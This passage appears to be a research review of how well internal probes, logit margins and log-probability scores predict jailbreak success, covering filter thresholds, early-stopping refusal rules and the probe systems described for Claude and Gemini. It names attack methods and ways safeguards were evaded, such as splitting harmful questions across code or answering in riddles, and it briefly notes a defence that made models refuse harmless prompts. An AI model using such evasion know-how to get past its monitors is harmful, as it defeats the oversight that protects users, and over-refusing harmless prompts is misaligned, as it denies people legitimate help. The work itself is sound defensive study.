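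Park and colleagues used a logit margin that runs the other way, from refusal to compliance, and it predicted success well on the same Llama model, though against different attacks. Their harmful-minus-benign direction also predicted success well, with a high projection read as a sign of refusal. Both methods use much the same kind of signal as the audit's scores and differ from them mainly in what a high value is supposed to predict.

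Retraining gives the clearest evidence that access isn't the problem. Luo and colleagues used the same internal features but trained a new classifier on success labels, keeping all versions of a request in the same cross-validation fold. On the wrapped harmful requests, the outcome AUROC rose from 0.220 to 0.930. A baseline that used each wrapper's success rate reached about 0.77, and classifiers trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.497. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a smaller gap of the same kind. On 70 harmful prompts that all had the same partial answer, a harmfulness direction had an AUROC of 0.64, and a probe trained on whether the model refused reached 0.85.

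The retrained classifier did less well on a wrapper left out of its training, with an AUROC of 0.875. All five wrappers are short, handwritten framings, so this is a milder test than the one in which Kirch and colleagues' probes did poorly on unfamiliar attack methods.

On 350 attack prompts from WildJailbreak, of which 133 succeeded, a classifier trained on the model's internals and outcome labels reached 0.725 in cross-validation. The intent-trained score reached only 0.359, so outcome labels again made a large difference. But a classifier that used only weighted word counts from the prompt reached 0.651, about two-thirds of the way from chance to the internal classifier's result. In a direct comparison, the internal classifier led by 0.077, with an interval of 0.016 to 0.139. On these prompts, someone with the text and some success labels could get most of the predictive value without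 access to the model's internals.

### What a filter would block

An outcome AUROC below 0.5 affects which attacks a filter stops. Luo and colleagues set two thresholds on the intent score, meant to block 5% and 10% of benign prompts, and applied them to the 100 wrapped harmful requests.

| | Nominal 5% | Nominal 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts blocked in a separate check | 5.7% | 11.1% |
| Failed attacks blocked | 31 of 73 | 59 of 73 |
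| Successful attacks blocked | 4 of 27 | 8 of 27 |
| Attacks let through | 65 | 33 |
| Successes among those let through | 23 (35%) | 19 (58%) |

At the 5% setting, the filter blocks 35 attacks, 31 of which would have failed anyway. The attacks that pass the filter are therefore more likely to succeed than the group as a whole, with a success rate of 35% compared with 27% before filtering.

The filter still helps, reducing the number of harmful responses from 27 to 23. Blocking 5.7% of all prompts at random would stop one or two of the 27 successes, so the score stops about 2.6 times as many while blocking the same share of benign prompts. Random blocking looks better only if it blocks 35% of the attacks, which would stop about nine successes but would also block 35% of benign prompts.

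The rising success rate also depends on the group containing only attacks. When the researchers added an equal number of wrapped benign prompts, the rate of harmful responses among admitted prompts was only 0.7 percentage points higher than under random blocking, compared with 8.4 points for attacks alone. They therefore describe the problem as a poor use of the filter's blocking budget and say the filter is better than no filter.

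They also estimate that the reversed ranking accounts for 24% of the 23 successful attacks the filter missed, or about five attacks. The filter would have missed 53% even without a wrapper, and another 23% got through because wrappers lower scores in general. At the 10% setting, the reversed ranking's share rises to 53%.

If the outcome-trained classifier blocked as many attacks as the 5% filter, only about 4 of the 65 attacks it let through (6%) would succeed, so it would stop about 23 of the 27 successful attacks. The comparison doesn't include benign prompts, so it is unclear how many of those the classifier would block.

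### Reversing the score

An AUROC of 0.220 for success is an AUROC of 0.780 for failure. This suggests that an intent score could predict refusal if its direction is chosen before testing. The plain requests already showed the reversal, so they could have guided that choice here, although five successes are weak evidence for it. Failure also includes outcomes other than refusal.

This can work on other models only if the reversal appears there too. Luo and colleagues gave the same 100 wrapped harmful requests to Mistral and Qwen, and also computed the score from each model's own attention weights. The table gives the outcome AUROC for every combination.

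| Score computed from | Llama's responses | Mistral's responses | Qwen's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.220 | 0.491 | 0.163 |
| Mistral | 0.292 | 0.470 | 0.190 |
| Qwen | 0.172 | 0.386 | 0.078 |
| Successes out of 100 | 27 | 70 | 10 |

Reversing the score would work on Llama and Qwen but not on Mistral, where 0.491 would become 0.509. Mistral gave harmful answers to 68 of the 100 requests even without a wrapper, so it evidently doesn't refuse most requests that look harmful. Harmfulness is therefore a weak basis for predicting refusal on such a model. Training probes on whether a model complied or refused may not fully solve this. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), such probes were substantially weaker on Mistral than on the other models, although Mistral's outcomes in that study were also unbalanced.

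In the first column of the table, Qwen's attention weights ranked Llama's outcomes at least as strongly as Llama's own did (0.172 against 0.220, with overlapping intervals). If the score reflected Llama's own decision to refuse, Qwen's weights should have ranked those outcomes less strongly. The result fits better with a score that reflects how harmful a prompt looks to models in general, which then predicts refusal on models that refuse harmful-looking prompts.

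Stronger attacks on Llama give mixed results. Besides GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, the researchers tested AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of attack strategies; TAP, which searches a tree of rewrites; Best-of-N, which tries many random variations; and Many-shot, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

| Attack | Successes by Llama Guard | Outcome AUROC, Llama Guard labels | Outcome AUROC, Qwen3 labels |
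|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 17 of 100 | 0.189 | 0.264 |
| AutoDAN | 34 of 100 | 0.195 | 0.237 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 19 of 50 | 0.284 | 0.515 |
| TAP | 8 of 50 | 0.310 | 0.206 |
| Best-of-N | 188 of 200 | 0.345 | 0.536 |
| Many-shot | 36 of 200 | 0.478 | 0.494 |
| PAIR | 52 of 100 | 0.485 | 0.425 |

With its sign reversed, the score would predict failure fairly well for GCG and AutoDAN under either judge, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.81. It would be useless for Many-shot and nearly useless for PAIR, and its usefulness for AutoDAN-Turbo and Best-of-N would depend on the judge. None of the original score's 14 intervals lies entirely above 0.5, so the reversed score is not clearly worse than chance for any of these attacks.

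One sign doesn't suit all attacks, perhaps because they affect the model differently. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) projected successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B onto separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. DAN, a persona prompt, left harmfulness high and lowered refusal, as did some of the jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues studied. PAIR lowered harmfulness and left refusal high, while CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code, lowered both. A reversed harmfulness score would therefore wrongly predict that a successful DAN prompt will fail. But the HARC analysis contains no failed attacks, so it can't show how well either direction separates failures from successes within one method. That may be why the audit shows no clear reversal for PAIR, even though PAIR lowered harmfulness in HARC.

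The choice of internal feature also matters. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, compared refused requests with successful attack versions of the same requests on Llama 2 and Llama 3. The attacks suppressed some attention heads, mostly in early layers, while others in the middle layers responded more strongly than they had to the plain requests. Luo and colleagues examined all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and found 22 that reliably ranked successes above failures, against about five expected by chance. Heads that were good at detecting intent tended to rank successes below failures most strongly, but a simulation without specialised heads reproduced most of that pattern.

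Comparing different attack methods by their harmfulness scores is riskier still. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) reports that successful jailbreaks lowered a harmfulness reading on most of the four models tested, but the size of the drop didn't match how often each method worked. An attack that hides the request among poetry-writing tasks produced one of the largest drops across models, yet it succeeded on 30% of requests to Qwen 14B, while an "evil confidant" persona with a smaller drop succeeded on 97%. A score that ranks attempts well within each method could therefore still rank a less dangerous method above a more dangerous one.

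### Ranking, calibration and threshold transfer

Reversing a score changes only how it ranks prompts, and a deployed filter also needs a threshold that works. As with probes on unfamiliar attacks, a new style of prompt can move every score to the same side of the threshold without changing the ranking. Resetting the threshold would fix the filter but not the calibration, so a score of 0.4 still might not mean a 40% chance that a prompt is harmful.

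Luo and colleagues measured these properties separately on changed versions of their data. The labels here mark harmful intent, not jailbreak success, and the score uses all the attention heads instead of 20. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability of harm and the share of prompts that are harmful. F1 combines precision with recall.

| Test prompts | AUROC | Calibration error | F1, original threshold | F1, threshold reset with new labels |
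|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| English after translation | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

The ranking is still useful on WildJailbreak, but the calibration error is eight times as large as on the original data, and F1 drops sharply at the original threshold. The researchers conclude that thresholds stop working before rankings do.

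Some of the drop in F1, however, comes from the data, because F1 depends on the share of harmful prompts, which differs between the sets. When the researchers gave harmful and benign prompts equal weight and chose the threshold on the original data under the same weighting, F1 on WildJailbreak was 0.790, close to the best possible 0.796. For this score, much of the apparent threshold failure reflects the mix of prompts and the arbitrary choice of 0.5 as the threshold. The refusal-logit score and a score based on a refusal direction still fell further short of their best possible F1.

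The researchers recalibrated the scores by fitting a logistic curve that converts them into probabilities, using held-out data from the original source. This cut the calibration error from 0.045 to 0.009 on that source and from 0.366 to 0.146 on WildJailbreak, but raised it from 0.041 to 0.171 on the translated English prompts, which were already well calibrated. Because the curve is increasing, it never changes the order of the scores, so it can't correct a ranking that has failed or reversed.

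Thresholds set on benign prompts, as in the filter example, can fail in a way that complaints from benign users would not reveal. A threshold meant to block 1% of benign prompts blocked only 0.2% of those in WildJailbreak. It caught 3% of the harmful prompts there, while a threshold chosen for that data would have caught 25%.

Some changes left the score little better than chance at separating harmful prompts from benign ones. When the researchers encoded only the harmful prompts, in base64 or two simple letter-substitution codes, the score's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89. When they encoded the benign prompts too, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. In the first test, the score was detecting the encoding, and a simple measure of character frequencies, computed without a language model, separated the two groups almost perfectly.

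Translation into Japanese reversed the intent ranking, with an AUROC of 0.228. The translated prompts were unusually similar to one another, so the researchers attribute the reversal to the translation software and don't treat it as reliable evidence about the score. Linear classifiers on the same features did even worse, with AUROCs between 0.01 and 0.08, although they had matched the decision trees on the original data.

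### Few successes, two judges and overlapping tests

The audit's most striking numbers come from only 27 successful attacks on Llama and 10 on Qwen. Luo and colleagues used one greedy response per prompt for the main result. When they sampled five responses per prompt instead, the outcome AUROC on Llama stayed between 0.202 and 0.252 under three definitions of success, so the low Llama score didn't depend on using greedy responses.

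No human checked the success labels. Llama Guard is a safety classifier, and Mu points out that such classifiers estimate whether a response contains harmful content, not whether it fulfils the harmful request. The intent score's outcome AUROC was 0.220 with Llama Guard's labels and also with those of Qwen3, a stricter judge whose rubric required substantive and actionable help. The outcome-trained classifier's AUROC fell from 0.930 with Llama Guard's labels to 0.883 with Qwen3's, and there were too few successes to show that it could predict outcomes within a wrapper. On Mistral, the two judges agreed on only 66% of the wrapped requests.

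Llama Guard also guided the search in several of the strong attacks, so its labels for those attacks aren't independent of the search. The ranking is still reversed for GCG and AutoDAN with labels from Qwen3, which wasn't used in either search.

The researchers found a bug in their code that had matched some saved scores and responses to the wrong requests in five of the seven strong-attack tests. They regenerated the affected results, and the main conclusions didn't change.

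The three-by-three table and the strong attacks, with two judges each, give 23 outcome AUROCs. Twelve have intervals entirely below 0.5, and none has an interval entirely above it. Counting these as separate tests overstates the evidence, because all 23 draw on the same pool of 200 requests. Luo and colleagues estimate that they carry about as much information as 2.5 independent tests. The pooled AUROC, which allows for shared requests and attack methods, is 0.313, with an interval of 0.212 to 0.422. Most of the underlying attempts are on Llama, and the Mistral results show that another model may have no reversal to exploit.

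## What API users, model hosts and developers can each deploy

Luo and colleagues could retrain their classifier on success labels because they ran Llama themselves. API users have no hidden states to train on, and often no log-probabilities either. The developer of a closed model can read both, along with the traffic of real users.

### Log-probabilities from commercial APIs

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, two of OpenAI's strongest models, return no log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, a request can include log-probability settings only if it sets reasoning effort to "none", which these two models don't accept. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept it, so API users can request log-probabilities from them with reasoning turned off.

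| Provider | Models | Log-probabilities per position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Up to 20, with reasoning off |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 20 |
| Google | Gemini 3.0 Pro and later | None |
| Anthropic | Claude | None |

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* reports whether log-probabilities are available for Google and Anthropic models, and *Echoes within the Reasoning* reports the caps of 20. The reference pages for LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, give the same limit for Gemini, with a range of 1 to 20.

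Support for log-probabilities can vary more than a table shows. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported getting the chosen token's log-probability from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but a server error when requesting two or more candidates. Another user later got 20 candidates from GPT-5.4 and an error from GPT-5.4-mini. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* reported that a request for 20 worked on the older GPT-4.1-nano. Support can also depend on the interface. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected the log-probability setting through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface, and a reply on Google's forum confirmed that this interface didn't support it.

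Reasoning can change whether a model refuses, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found, so log-probabilities from GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off may be poor predictors of its behavior with reasoning on. According to OpenAI's guide, the temperature setting is also unavailable with reasoning on, so API users can't request greedy decoding. A single response from GPT-6 Astra is then one random sample, so measuring how often an attack works takes repeated calls.

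### What survives in the top 20

Park and colleagues simulated a short list of log-probabilities on Llama-3.1-8B to test how it would affect their logit margin. They used 60 attempts for each of their three attacks. At every step they kept the *k* highest logits, set the rest to minus infinity, and recomputed the margin from whichever listed words were left.

| Attack | Refusal tokens left in top 20 | Correlation with full margin, top 20 | Refusal tokens left in top 200 | Correlation with full margin, top 200 |
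|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn | 2.7% | −0.12 | 10.6% | 0.47 |
| GCG | 3.2% | −0.01 | 10.9% | 0.04 |
| DeepInception | 2.0% | −0.07 | 6.5% | 0.39 |

Of the 51 tokens on Llama's refusal list, only one or two on average are among the 20 most likely, along with about one compliance token. The margin is supposed to average ten tokens from each list. At *k* = 20, the recomputed margin had the same sign as the full one only 52% to 58% of the time. It was off by 3.8 to 6.0 on average, which is more than the entire range of the model's average margins over the response, all of which lie between −1.5 and 1.3.

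This rules out the margin for an ordinary API user, but top-20 data might still predict jailbreak success. Park and colleagues measured how well the truncated margin reproduces the full one, but they give no AUROC for the truncated version. They also averaged over whole responses. Halfway through a sentence about chemistry, "Sorry" and "Sure" are both unlikely to be among the top 20 next words, whatever the model does next. Results may be quite different at the first few positions, where such words are more likely.

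A score designed for short lists could also use missing words, because a word outside the list can't be more likely than the last word on it. Suppose "Sure" has a log-probability of −0.1, the 20th word has −9.0, and "Sorry" doesn't appear. The logit of "Sorry" must then be at least 8.9 below that of "Sure", though the exact difference is unknown.

Single-Pass Detection caught most attacks on GPT models using only five log-probabilities per position, but its tests included no failed attacks. Park and colleagues have data on many failed attacks, so they could train a classifier on the simulated top-20 lists and test whether it separates successful attacks from failed ones.

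### Estimating a model's vulnerability from text alone

Someone who sees only a model's text output can estimate how vulnerable the model is to jailbreaks overall. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) does this by comparing a new model's answers with those of models whose attack success rates are known. The method estimates one rate for the whole model, so it doesn't predict which attempts will succeed.

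They send the same prompts to every model and use a text-embedding model to turn each response into a vector. The distance between two models is the root-mean-square distance between their vectors for the same prompts. Multidimensional scaling then places each model as a point in eight dimensions, roughly preserving those distances, so models that answer alike end up close together. A regression on the points predicts the new model's success rate.

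The test used 79 models and 2,622 attack prompts. In each of 200 random splits, Helm and colleagues treated 50 models as known and predicted how vulnerable the other 29 were. With 50 prompts per new model, their combined method identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for random ranking.

Most of that accuracy comes from the share of the 50 attacks that worked, which gets 84% of the weight when the combined method averages it with the map's prediction. Compared with using the share alone, the combined method reduced the average error by only 0.003 at 50 prompts, but by 0.052 at five. This makes sense because a success rate of 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points when measured on 50 prompts and 22 when measured on five.

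It's also unclear how many people need this saving. In another part of the study, the researchers made about 1.5 million API calls for about $1,000. At that price, sending all 2,622 prompts to a model costs less than two dollars. The saving would matter more when the model is expensive, when humans judge the responses, or when a company wants to test hundreds of system prompts. Helm and colleagues tried 100 system prompts on one small Gemma model and found success rates from 22% to 80%. Using 50 prompts per configuration, they identified the most vulnerable quarter of configurations with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.86.

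Harmless prompts worked about as well as the median category of harmful ones for placing models on the map. That could help API users whose provider forbids sending attacks. It also suggests that the map captures a model's general style of answering. The main judge counted a response as a success if it had at least ten characters and no listed refusal phrase, so the predicted quantity is close to a non-refusal rate. Results were similar with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

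The researchers also tested a defence that needs only text access. They put one example of an attack and a refusal before each prompt. They used the example that had worked best on the nearest model for which they had optimised one. This cut attack success by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 when they took the example from a model by the same provider.

When each model used the example optimised for it, the share of 100 harmless prompts that the models answered fell from 73% to 41%. On attacks that the researchers hadn't used to choose the example, harmful answers fell by about as much, so the example seems to make models refuse more prompts whether or not they are harmful.

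### Stopping a response after five tokens

A company hosting an open-weight model can read the full logits while the model generates a response and can stop the response early. Under Park and colleagues' early-stopping rule, the host replaces the response with a standard refusal if the margin hasn't fallen below zero within five tokens.

The rule cut successful attacks from 285 to 94 of the 720 attempts (39.6% to 13.1%). The effect depends heavily on the attack.

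| Model | GCG | DeepInception | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8.3% → 1.7% | 55.0% → 8.3% | 5.0% → 5.0% |
| Mistral | 56.7% → 53.3% | 80.0% → 0% | 5.0% → 5.0% |
| Qwen | 76.7% → 8.3% | 58.3% → 5.0% | 40.0% → 40.0% |
| Gemma | 33.3% → 11.7% | 38.3% → 0% | 18.3% → 18.3% |

The rule stopped almost every successful DeepInception attack but none of the 41 successful multi-turn attacks. It allows a response if the margin falls below zero even once in the first five tokens, which must have happened in all 41. The rule would therefore not protect a host whose users mostly attack through long conversations.

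In a separate check, the rule halted no plain benign requests. Park and colleagues don't say how many requests they tested. If there were 60, as in each of their conditions, zero halts would still be compatible with a true halt rate of up to about 5%.

The rule also flags a harmless answer unless its margin falls below zero within five tokens, which is odd because such a fall is supposed to indicate a turn towards refusal. Plain requests seem to avoid being flagged only because the margin's sign on benign prompts mostly reflects their format.

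The rule is only moderately selective among prompts that share a format. It stops 67% of successful attacks, but also 46.0% of benign requests wrapped in the same formats. Some of these false halts would affect real users, who are unlikely to add GCG suffixes to their questions but do write role-play and hold long conversations.

The gated variant, which also checks the margin before the response, halted 12.6% of the wrapped benign requests. It cut the attack success rate by 17.1 percentage points, to 22.5%, compared with a cut of 26.5 points under the original rule. It therefore stopped 43% of successful attacks, and its tradeoff is better than the original rule's. On Llama, the gate reduced false halts from 52.8% to 6.1%, while the cut in attack success shrank only from 17.8 points to 14.4. On Gemma, it removed all the false halts but lost nearly half of the reduction in attack success.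 A host knows which model it is running, so it could set a separate threshold for each.

Park and colleagues describe the rule as a test of their margin, not a complete defence. They took the five-token window from their analysis of the same 720 attempts, so the rule may perform worse on new attacks.

Running all four models and recording hidden states at three layers took under an hour on one consumer graphics card. A host with enough compute to calculate the margin therefore usually has enough for a probe, which it could train on success labels from its own model.

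### The probe in Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic uses to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system looks for exchanges that would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's earlier design had one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. Attackers got around it by splitting a question across functions in code, or by having the model answer in riddles that made sense only when read with the prompt. The researchers therefore switched to exchange classifiers, which read the response together with the prompt while the model is writing. Such tricks also made the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, one reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%.

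Running a separate language model over all the text takes a lot of compute, so Anthropic added a linear probe on Claude's hidden states. At each token, the probe joins the hidden states from all layers into one vector and computes a single logit from it. Using fewer layers gave worse results.

**Training.** The labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for saying so. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this in two steps. They first average the probe's logits over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one stray high value has less effect. If *z*ₜ is this average at token *t*, the loss for an exchange is

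Σₜ *w*ₜ × BCE(*y*, σ(*z*ₜ)), with *w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ/τ)

Here *y* is the exchange's label, σ converts a logit into a probability, and BCE is binary cross-entropy (−log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct label). The constant τ is 1. The weights *w*ₜ concentrate the loss on the tokens where the probe's predicted probability of harm is highest.

Suppose a harmful exchange has averaged logits of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions. The last position gets 99.8% of the weight, and the loss is about 0.06. With equal weights the loss would be 2.7, and almost all of it would come from the harmless opening. If the exchange were harmless, the same logits would give a loss of 3.0, because the confident false alarm at the end would get nearly all the weight. This weighting suits a filter that reads text as it appears, since a single flag blocks the rest of the response.

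Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how much compute a probe needs with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model that they assume has 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. A probe on all layers needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

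Each classifier's threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The classifiers were then compared on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack earlier versions. About 1.4% of attacks got past the best probe. The probe did better than a small fine-tuned language model and almost as well as one three times that size, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

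Averaging the probe's logit with the larger classifier's worked better than using either alone. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well. The two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with either, which would explain why the combination helps.

In the final system, the probe runs on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's logits determines whether the system refuses. The table compares this system with Anthropic's earlier designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

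| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute saving is very large and hard to dispute. The gain in robustness is less certain because it is based on a single vulnerability. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the payments to attackers changed between tests. Even so, attackers spent 1,736 hours and none found a method that worked on all eight questions.

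The probe reduced the compute the system needed, but it doesn't appear to have lowered the refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first such system. However, their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and both systems without a probe refused less than the final one.

The labels mark exchanges with harmful content that the model should refuse. A fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 classifier produced the probe's labels, so the probe learned to imitate that classifier. The results support a claim about detecting harmful exchanges, but they don't show that a score taken before the response begins can predict whether Claude will comply. The attack success rates measure Claude and its filter together, and the paper doesn't report how well the probe ranks attacks that would have succeeded above those Claude would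 have refused on its own.

A developer does not need that ranking, because the system is meant to block harmful text and can keep monitoring the response until such text appears. Monitoring the response may also catch attacks whose prompts look mild. Luo and colleagues' prompt-only filter mostly blocked attacks that would have failed anyway.

### Gemini and very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks by reading only the prompt. Security experts labelled many of the training prompts as attacks or as legitimate security work, so the labels mark harmful intent and don't record what Gemini answered. The paper's findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

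Much of the paper concerns prompts of up to a million tokens. The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores, which fails when the harmful part is short. If someone hides a harmful request of 100 tokens that score 5 each among 900,000 tokens of code that score −1 each, the average is −0.9993, compared with −1 for the code alone.

Taking the highest score of any token solves this but causes false alarms, because among a million tokens a few will score high by chance. One such probe flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues compute weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and then take the highest. The attention probe in the table also uses a weighted average, but over the whole prompt.

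| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

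The researchers trained all three probes only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because attacks are rare. The selected probe's weighted error is close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of the probe outperforms all the language models they tested, but in their main table its error is 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sending Flash the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about gave a lower error than using either alone, though the error bars were wide.

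The rewritten attacks are the only test set in which the researchers checked outcomes. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each request into a story, and an automated judge confirmed that the response was harmful. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these attacks, compared with 8.6% of plain attacks. The set contains no stories that failed to produce a harmful response, so the story format may account for the whole difference. Still, 42.5% is the more relevant figure for anyone interested in successful jailbreaks, and it is far worse than one would expect from the overall error.

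Someone who knows a probe is in place can search for prompts that evade it, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to stop such adaptive attacks.

### What an outside auditor would need

Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking versions of Anthropic's system. They don't say what access these testers had. Charnock and colleagues and *Frontier AI Auditing* both report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access.

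An auditor who can send prompts and read responses can measure an attack success rate, provided the company discloses the settings and doesn't change them during the test. Checking a logit margin requires more access, but not the full logits. For Park and colleagues' word lists on Llama, the log-probabilities of about 100 chosen tokens would be enough.

An auditor may be able to test a developer's probe without seeing any activations or weights. The developer could run the probe on the auditor's prompts and return one score per token. If it also returned the responses the model would have given without the filter, the auditor could label which attacks succeeded and compute the probe's AUROC for distinguishing them from failed attacks. Neither Anthropic's nor Google DeepMind's paper reports this figure. The auditor could also use the labels and scores to check whether the probe misses some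 kinds of successful attack more than others.

An auditor can't tell from an existing probe's scores what a better probe would detect. Luo and colleagues had to train a new classifier on Llama's internal features to learn that those features could predict jailbreak success, and an auditor would have to do the same. The auditor would need either the activations or a developer willing to run the auditor's training code on its own machines.
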